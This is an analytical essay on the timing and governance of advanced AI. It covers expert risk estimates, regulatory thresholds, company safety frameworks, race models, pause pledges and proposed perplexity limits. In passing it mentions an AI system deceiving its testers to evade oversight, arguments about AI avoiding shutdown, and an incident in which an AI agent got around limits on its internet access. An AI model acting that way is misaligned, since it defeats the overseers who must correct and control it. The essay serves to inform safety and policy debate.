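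It is doubtful that this supports faster AI development. The paper's basic result applies when everything speeds up at once, including vaccines and safety rules. In one of its own examples, only the dangerous technology speeds up while safety policy keeps its old pace, and a catastrophe that people had some chance of avoiding becomes certain. A burst of automated AI research would look more like that example, since parliaments would not speed up with it. Timing also matters less if the danger comes from switching on a more capable system rather than from the years spent living with it, because switching it on sooner doesn't make that step safer.

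Trammell and Aschenbrenner judge a policy by whether humanity survives, which gives weight to everyone who might ever live. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately counts only people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, that would rise to about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately had a chance x of killing everyone, it would still lengthen expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

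The 97% limit comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. Discounting future years at 3% a year, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, would lower the limit to 44%, because a life expectancy of 1,400 years would then be worth only about 1.8 times as much as one of 40.

Bostrom considers the choice between launching now and never launching too simple, because people can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. In most of his cases, the best delay is at most a few years. He finds that an early launch is favoured when safety progress is slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. He often finds it best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, since researchers learn most when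 they can test the real system. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Expected years of life is a strange thing to maximise for a whole species. By that measure, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years each would be an improvement, which hardly anyone would accept. The measure also gives no weight to the later generations that extinction would prevent. In a note accompanying *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and stressed that an overall judgement would need factors he had left out. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless calls the paper's case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

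Even among people alive now, the best launch date differs. Someone old or seriously ill gains more from an early launch than someone young and healthy, and Jones finds that poor people would accept more risk than rich people. Nobody can opt out, so whoever sets the limit on risk decides for billions of people who would have chosen differently.

### Limits set in advance

In aviation and nuclear power, a regulator states how often a disaster may happen, and the designer has to show that the design meets the figure. The limits and goals below come from American and British regulators.

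| Regulator | Event | Highest frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor a year |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | A nuclear site accident that kills 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 a year |
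| UK Health and Safety Executive | Death of any one member of the public from an industrial hazard | 1 in 10,000 a year |

British regulators also set a second, lower limit and consider a yearly risk of death below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Engineers therefore weigh costs, but only after ruling out risks above the upper limit, whatever their benefits.

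Regulators based the aviation figure on past accident rates. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed a total of one such failure per 10 million flight-hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, which left one per billion flight-hours for each. Engineers calculate the rate for a new design from the failure rates of its parts, which they know from testing and long service. Nobody could confirm it by test flights, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years.

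AI developers have no such record, and an AI model has no parts with known failure rates. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which covers discussions at the AI Action Summit, warns against a simple analogy with aviation and nuclear power for similar reasons. Taken literally, the analogy also gives extraordinary results. The British limit for individuals would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, because everyone would share the same risk. But regulators want large accidents to be rarer than small ones. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the nuclear limit would allow an accident that killed eight billion people once every eight trillion years. No regulator has proposed this limit, and no analyst could check it. Jones's planner at γ = 2 would accept a 4.9% chance of extinction for faster growth alone.

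### Thresholds for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make the main case for setting explicit limits for AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which has the same title as the OECD article. They define a risk threshold as a statement of how much risk would be too much, for instance that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Companies more often use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are due. Testers can at least try to measure an ability, but an ability matters only because of the harm it could lead to. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend first deciding how much risk is tolerable, using this to set the capability thresholds, and then mostly relying on those for day-to-day decisions.

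In practice, developers often skip the first step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established industries work out a tolerable level of risk, while AI developers usually rely on capability thresholds instead. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons identify a real concern, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that they are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the developer promises an "acceptable" level of risk without defining that level.

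Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it changes the risk compared with some baseline, and they choose different baselines. If the baseline is whatever rivals already sell, small increases can accumulate without any single release looking alarming. After 20 releases, each 10% riskier than the last, the risk is nearly seven times as high.

*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests, as an example, that each company should cause less than a 1% existential risk per month. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk for a coming period, and a regulator would act on a weighted average of their estimates. Spread evenly over the hours in a month, 1% is about 14,000 times the FAA's figure for one type of aircraft failure. Three companies at 1% a month would create a 42% chance of catastrophe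 in 18 months.

The group calls the figure "enormously high" and doesn't claim the public should be content with it. In its example, unrestrained development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the United States could lower that to about 40% at best while staying ahead of China. A limit set this way reflects what a government can achieve during a race, so it could come down if China restrained itself too.

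*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests whether a company could keep to a risk ceiling near 1% a month without falling more than 12 months behind schedule. In its scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the final model's monthly risk without extra safety research would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. If every available chip went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Development would normally last 18 months, so the company has 30 months including the permitted delay. It can't meet both the ceiling and the deadline if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

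Gan proposes doing safety research first and then repeating the normal development path. In his scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts development a year late needs only an eighth of its chips for it instead of half, and can use the rest to improve safety. If safety research is only just productive enough for this method, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers would get no value from the company's services in the first two years, and would lose 13% of the value over five years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the model leaves out how a rival might respond, so the 8% is only an estimate of what restraint could achieve if the assumptions hold.

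Many specialists doubt that anyone could enforce a limit of this kind yet. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts, mostly from the OECD's network, and 166 (44%) took part in late 2024. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and that companies might underestimate risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. The survey didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so its results may overstate support for them.

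### What experts estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the largest survey on how likely a catastrophe is, which Schuett and colleagues did not ask. Jones cites it as a reason to take the risk seriously. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15%. The median estimate of the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity was 5%. The median was also 5% when they limited the question to the next 100 years, and 10% when they asked about such an outcome resulting from humans being unable to control advanced AI. The averages were higher, between 14% and 19%, because a minority gave very large figures.

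The 10% median for extinction through loss of control is higher than the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind, even though the second risk includes the first. Different respondents answered each version of the question, so no individual need have been inconsistent, but a change of wording evidently moves the median as much as any argument might. It is also hard to know whether the 85% who didn't reply were less worried or just busier, and the technology has changed a great deal since 2023.

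*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) compared the forecasts of experts with those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The organisers recruited 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters for a tournament in 2022. Participants argued with one another for months and earned rewards for persuasive reasoning. At the end, the median AI expert still put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

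*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, helps to explain the gap. One camp of respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about avoiding shutdown, and the least worried were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about these ideas might make people worry, or worried people might read more about them.

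These percentages express how strongly people believe something, rather than frequencies. The FAA's figure of one failure in a billion hours describes an event that could happen repeatedly across a large fleet. Extinction from AI can happen only once, so no record of outcomes could show that 5% was right and 0.5% wrong. Forecasters can show skill on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as elections, but nobody knows whether that skill carries over to an unprecedented event.

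An estimate of the risk also reflects both how dangerous a researcher thinks the technology is and how well they expect people to respond. One researcher may answer 5% because they think AI is fairly harmless, and another because they think it is lethal but are confident that governments will step in. The second estimate is no reason to relax, since it holds only if governments do step in.

These differences are large enough to reverse the economists' advice. For a planner at γ = 2, faster growth alone justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. The median in the Grace survey is almost equal to that limit, the averages are well above it, and the superforecasters' figure is far below it. Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the matter, because the result can be a figure that no assessor believes. For example, two estimates of 0.4% and one of 75% average about 25%.

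### Four chances to survive

One way to make such disagreements clearer is to break the estimate into parts. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from two claims: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. People survive if either claim is false, and each way in which it could be false is a "survival story". They describe four:

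1. Scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. People ban the research that would make it extremely powerful.
3. AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
4. Its goals would lead it to do so, but people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

Humanity perishes only if all four layers of defence fail. The probability of that is the chance that the obstacles fail, times the chance that a ban fails given that the obstacles have failed, and so on for the remaining layers. If each layer fails half the time and the failures are independent, the risk is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25%. Someone who thinks each layer fails 90% of the time gets 66%. To bring the risk below 1%, every layer would have to hold more than two times out of three. Moderate differences of opinion about each layer therefore produce very large differences in the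 total risk.

Two people can also use these steps to find where they disagree. With time horizons doubling every few months, an even chance that scientific obstacles will stop AI seems too optimistic. If that layer fails 90% of the time and each of the other three fails half the time, the risk is about 11%. The fourth layer, oversight, is also weaker than it looks, because people have to keep catching dangerous systems for as long as such systems exist. If oversight had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would probably fail within a century.

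Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Suppose a single cause decides whether all four layers hold, and it defeats them half the time. Each layer still fails half the time, but the risk is now 50%, and three of the four layers add nothing. A single cause defeated the backup systems on a DC-10 airliner in 1989. The plane had three separate hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces, and losing all three seemed almost impossible. Then a fan disk in the tail engine broke apart, and the debris disabled all three. More than a hundred people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa.

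Even an unlikely shared cause can account for most of the total risk. Suppose it has a 10% chance of defeating all four layers at once, the layers otherwise fail independently, and each layer still fails half the time overall. The risk is then 13.5%, more than twice the 6.25% it would be if all failures were independent. A fifth layer of the same kind would halve the risk in the independent case, but here it would lower the risk only to 11.6%, and no number of further layers could bring it below 10%.

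Failures can also offset one another. For example, a frightening accident caused by badly aligned AI might finally persuade governments to agree on a ban. The four stories also leave out some existential risks. Even if alignment and oversight both succeeded, a ruler could use perfectly obedient AI to hold power forever.

Several shared causes could make more than one layer fail. An AI system that could deceive its testers might make alignment look successful and also evade oversight. Very fast progress would already have defeated the first layer and would leave too little time for the others. Competition may be the most familiar cause. A company afraid of losing its lead has reason to lobby against a ban, rush its alignment research and spend less on oversight.

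## Company safety frameworks and the pressure of competition

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, write most of the rules for their own riskiest products. They publish these rules as safety frameworks, policies that specify which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Under a typical framework, the company sets a capability threshold, tests whether a model has reached it, adds safeguards if it has, decides whether to go ahead, and publishes its reasons.

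Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use an existing type of these weapons. A higher threshold covers novel weapons. After testing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the known-weapons threshold but not the higher one, though it admitted some uncertainty about the latter. It published this judgement in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic gave direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations. It released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as the model before it, including classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen conversations.

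Anthropic had changed that threshold in May 2026. The old wording, still on its Frontier Safety Roadmap in October, describes models that could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. The new wording describes models that can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. It is broader in that it includes weapons no worse than Covid-19, but a model must be much more capable to meet it. In June, Anthropic wrote in another system card that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic judged, less confidently than for earlier models, that Mythos 5 was below the new threshold, a judgment that would have been harder to make under the old one.

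Anthropic says the new wording fits the danger better, which may be true. But a company that sets the threshold and measures the model can respond to an awkward test result by changing the threshold or the way it measures.

### The threshold for automated research

Of Anthropic's thresholds, the one for automated AI research matters most for superintelligence. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic would also consider the threshold reached if AI progress doubled in speed and automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

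Doubling here means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81 times, so progress has doubled if developers achieve about that in one year. Doubling each researcher's productivity might not be enough, because twice the research effort doesn't always produce twice the progress.

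In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady or slowing pace of progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be much slower without AI. For example, if human researchers ran short of ideas and their progress halved, AI could double it back to normal without reaching the threshold. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate. The company would still depend on AI for much of its research, and its staff would have to trust work they could no longer fully replace.

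It is also hard to tell whether progress has doubled. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The company's clearest tests could no longer detect improvements because models had reached the top of the scale. METR's October estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is inconclusive, because its range extends well below and above a factor of two and its baseline differs somewhat from Anthropic's.

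The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan consists mostly of activities. The company will complete ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, assess its models' alignment, and test its safeguards more thoroughly than outside hackers do. It will also publish its findings and have at least one outside expert review them.

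The industry-wide recommendation describes results that developers should demonstrate. A developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its model would not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including a team backed by a leading state and the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive. The developer should also show that the AI itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and treat the evidence with suspicion, since AI may have produced or manipulated much of it. Anthropic could complete its own plan and still be unable to show these results. The company says that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

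### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer must approve it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on how much risk Anthropic's models add to that already posed by rivals' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The Trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

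A report may describe the company as it was 30 days before publication, so its contents can be seven months old when the next report appears. At the pace METR measured, time horizons nearly quadruple in that period. Anthropic reduces this problem by promising a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

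An outside review is compulsory only if a model has reached the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. The Trust can request one at other times, but had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did review part of the first report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. That was a criticism of the argument, not a finding that the risk was high. Under the policy, such a verdict doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

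The reports can still contain unwelcome news. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release, though the company was not slowing development overall.

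The Frontier Safety Roadmap is the closest thing Anthropic has to a schedule. It sets dated goals. Anthropic publicly records whether it has met them, but describes them as "not hard commitments". The main goals stood as follows on 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find ways around biological-weapons safeguards better than outside hackers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
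| Build prototypes of extreme security measures | First part moved from 15 May to 30 September 2026 | Mostly achieved, without matching physical security |
| Check that training and behaviour match Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should act | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Keep central records of critical AI development and search them with AI | 1 January 2027 | Open |
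| Harden internal systems against theft and sabotage | 1 July 2027 | Open |
| Propose how governments can give independent evaluators deeper access | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Propose ways for governments to limit the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |

The completed goal had a clear test, which compared Anthropic's automated hacking system with people who had competed for rewards, across eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations, and it took one or two days instead of weeks or months. Anthropic ran and graded the comparison itself.

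The retired goal is more worrying. Anthropic had done part of the work, including regular alignment assessments, but had tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routine checks of a sample of training data because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The company is still considering what should replace the goal, so the Roadmap has no dated goal for alignment, even though Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

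### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI Safety Index

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes, so the safeguards must be in place during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar but calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its recent updates added manipulation of people, misalignment and risks from models used only within the company.

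The frameworks differ more in who can stop a model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, criticises OpenAI for letting its leadership override the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group. It also criticises Google DeepMind because it is unclear which body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The Index recommends measurable thresholds for both companies and urges OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely. OpenAI had made some progress on this by September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) described a compulsory alignment test for the company's Astra model before broader internal use.

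Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the index, using 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety frameworks alone, the top three earned a B-, a C+ and a C. Every company did badly on existential safety, which includes a company's strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. The accompanying text gives C- as the upper limit for these grades, but the highest on the scorecard is D+.

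The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, and several of its reviewers are well known for similar concerns. Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, and each reviewer could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The evidence was mostly public and the institute couldn't verify companies' claims, so a low grade can mean poor safety or just poor disclosure. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objects that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. These limitations make small differences, such as between a C and a C+, unreliable. They don't account for the low existential-safety grades, because a company with a convincing strategy would have strong reason to publish it.

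### The pledges to pause

As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. This commitment applied regardless of what competitors did, and it was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with the current framework, which separates its own plans from its recommendations for everyone. It argued that the risk to society depends on all developers. If one paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

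Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a model that has reached the automated-research threshold:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

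Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A binding promise would be most useful in that situation, but keeping it would also hurt Anthropic the most. The company says it remains free to pause at any time and would strongly consider doing so.

Other companies have made similar changes. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Its reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. This criticism holds even if the new policy is more realistic,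 because rivals and governments now have less reason to believe the next promise.

Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in September that the company's framework still requires it to slow down or stop when proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk, though OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable.

The companies have nonetheless paused briefly, even though no commitment required them to. According to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable model in September after a series of safety incidents. In one, an AI agent got around limits on its internet access, and users' images leaked. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing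 Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

These pauses show that competition leaves companies some room for caution, though how much is uncertain. At the pace METR has measured, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks. A company that needed two years to solve a safety problem would fall much further behind than one that needed six weeks.

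### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how much safety competitors would give up to build powerful AI first. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

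Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. If e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, so the second team cuts its safety to win if es is greater than Δ. The highest safety level the leader can choose and still stay ahead is therefore Δ/e, which leaves a 1 − Δ/e chance of disaster. If the lead is at least e, the leader can choose complete safety.

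With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. Reducing enmity to 0.4 lowers it to 50%, and reducing enmity to 0.2 lowers it to zero. Adding teams usually raises the risk because it shrinks the gap between the top two. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

The model also predicts that information about capabilities can increase the danger. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and know neither their own capability nor their rival's, both choose complete safety. If they know both capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 42%, because a team that is slightly behind knows how much safety it must give up to win.

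These percentages are not forecasts. The real race has no single finishing line, and companies can learn from minor accidents. Safety doesn't always slow a company down, since customers want reliable AI. The model also leaves out binding agreements, the obvious solution to the problem.

The model is still useful for examining Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead closely resembles the model, in which the leader can give up its lead for safety but no more than that. The claim that a lone pause makes the world less safe holds only if the company that pauses would have been more careful than those that continue. Without that assumption, if the leader of three teams in the model withdrew, the average chance of disaster would stay the same, because the gap between second and third is on average as large as the gap between first and second. The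 AI Safety Index gives Anthropic some support for believing that it is more careful, but its rivals can believe the same of themselves.

### Calls to slow down together

A coordinated pause would address companies' reluctance to stop alone. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). According to Fortune (2026), the company supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Four days later, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). The head of Google DeepMind also said he would support a pause.

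None of the companies offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute noted that they had not defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge. Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, listed building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals in the same post. They argue that people will need such systems to make enough progress on alignment. Even if they are right, OpenAI was asking for the means to slow down while pursuing the development most likely to make a slowdown urgent.

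The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, considers a global pause unworkable. It would require every government and every firm in the computer industry to take part, and rival states would neither trust one another to stop nor let others inspect their most advanced hardware and software. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban on AI development. A temporary limit on the most advanced models would at first require the cooperation of only the few companies able to build them, though others would catch up while those companies waited. Any lasting arrangement would require states to agree on ways to verify one another's compliance.

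### Limits on capability

In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested something more specific than a pause. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could rise as safety measures improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase, and that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They want limits even for well-aligned AI, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

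A limit has to be defined by some measure, and Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss for that token is −ln p. Perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>, where L is the average loss over a text. A model that always predicted the correct next token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

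Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's average loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. That is a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes his proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit to not crossing a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One example of such a milestone is finding a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

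Perplexity has advantages for this purpose because developers already measure it, and it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. A limit on computing power alone would miss gains in efficiency. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures.

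But Kaplan doubts that loss would work well as a limit. Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by trial and error. He also thinks developers could easily game the measure, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast over time as the best models overall. A cap might therefore, at most, halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller if developers shifted to other kinds of training, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

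Another problem, Davidmanheim points out, is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.58, and the second model wrongly appears more advanced. Developers could solve this by measuring loss per character on the same text. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

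Perplexity is harder to connect to the aim of limiting AI relative to people. Language models have predicted the next token better than people for years, including models that were much worse than people at everything else. No value of perplexity corresponds to human ability, so somebody would have to choose the limit another way.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures also gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the race model, this kind of information tempts a team just behind the leader to cut back on safety. Companies can't keep to a common limit without sharing such information, so they would be wise to agree on the limit soon after they start sharing it.

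### Six questions for the companies

Anthropic's policy addresses more of the questions a roadmap must answer than OpenAI's proposal does, but only OpenAI's proposal would set a common stopping point.

| Question | Anthropic's policy and Roadmap | OpenAI's proposed limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What end state? | Catastrophic risk stays low while AI advances rapidly | People stay in control, with AI below a limit that can rise |
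| What trigger? | Capability thresholds, mostly described in words | A value of perplexity and other measures, still to be agreed |
| What action? | More safeguards and a written safety argument, with a promised delay in two situations | Developers stop at the limit until they meet a safety milestone |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and Trust | Developers jointly, by a process still to be agreed |
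| How do others check? | Risk Reports and some outside reviews | Shared standards of transparency |
| What if a step fails? | Anthropic discloses the failure and considers a pause | No stated means of enforcement |

The last row is the weakest for both companies. If Anthropic misses a goal on its Roadmap, it must explain this in its next Risk Report, but it may keep training more capable models in the meantime. If a company broke a common limit, the others would have little reason to stay below it, and the agreement could collapse just when it was needed. Only someone outside the companies could impose a penalty that they couldn't waive. OpenAI now supports compulsory national safety rules in the United States. Anthropic has promised that by 15 January 2027 it will publish either a proposal for how governments could limit the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against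 publishing one.

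## Technical plans for AI more capable than people

Developers shape AI models largely by judging their work and rewarding what they approve of. This works only if the judge can tell good work from bad. A spectator who sees the Go program AlphaGo play a strange move often can't tell whether it is a blunder or a brilliant move, but the end of the game shows which it was. If a superintelligence proposed a design for its own successor, people might be just as unable to judge it. By the time the results showed whether the design was good, they might no longer be able to correct or stop the new system.

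Geoffrey Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, at Google DeepMind and as chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a research non-profit. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and uses it to stress that the most basic disputes about AI's future and safety are unresolved. He expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, so he thinks people will have to act without an answer and should pause AI development now. Unresolved disputes don't by themselves make the odds even, and other experts considering the same disputes estimate the risk at 5%. But his case for acting early would hold even at 5%, because it requires only a substantial risk.

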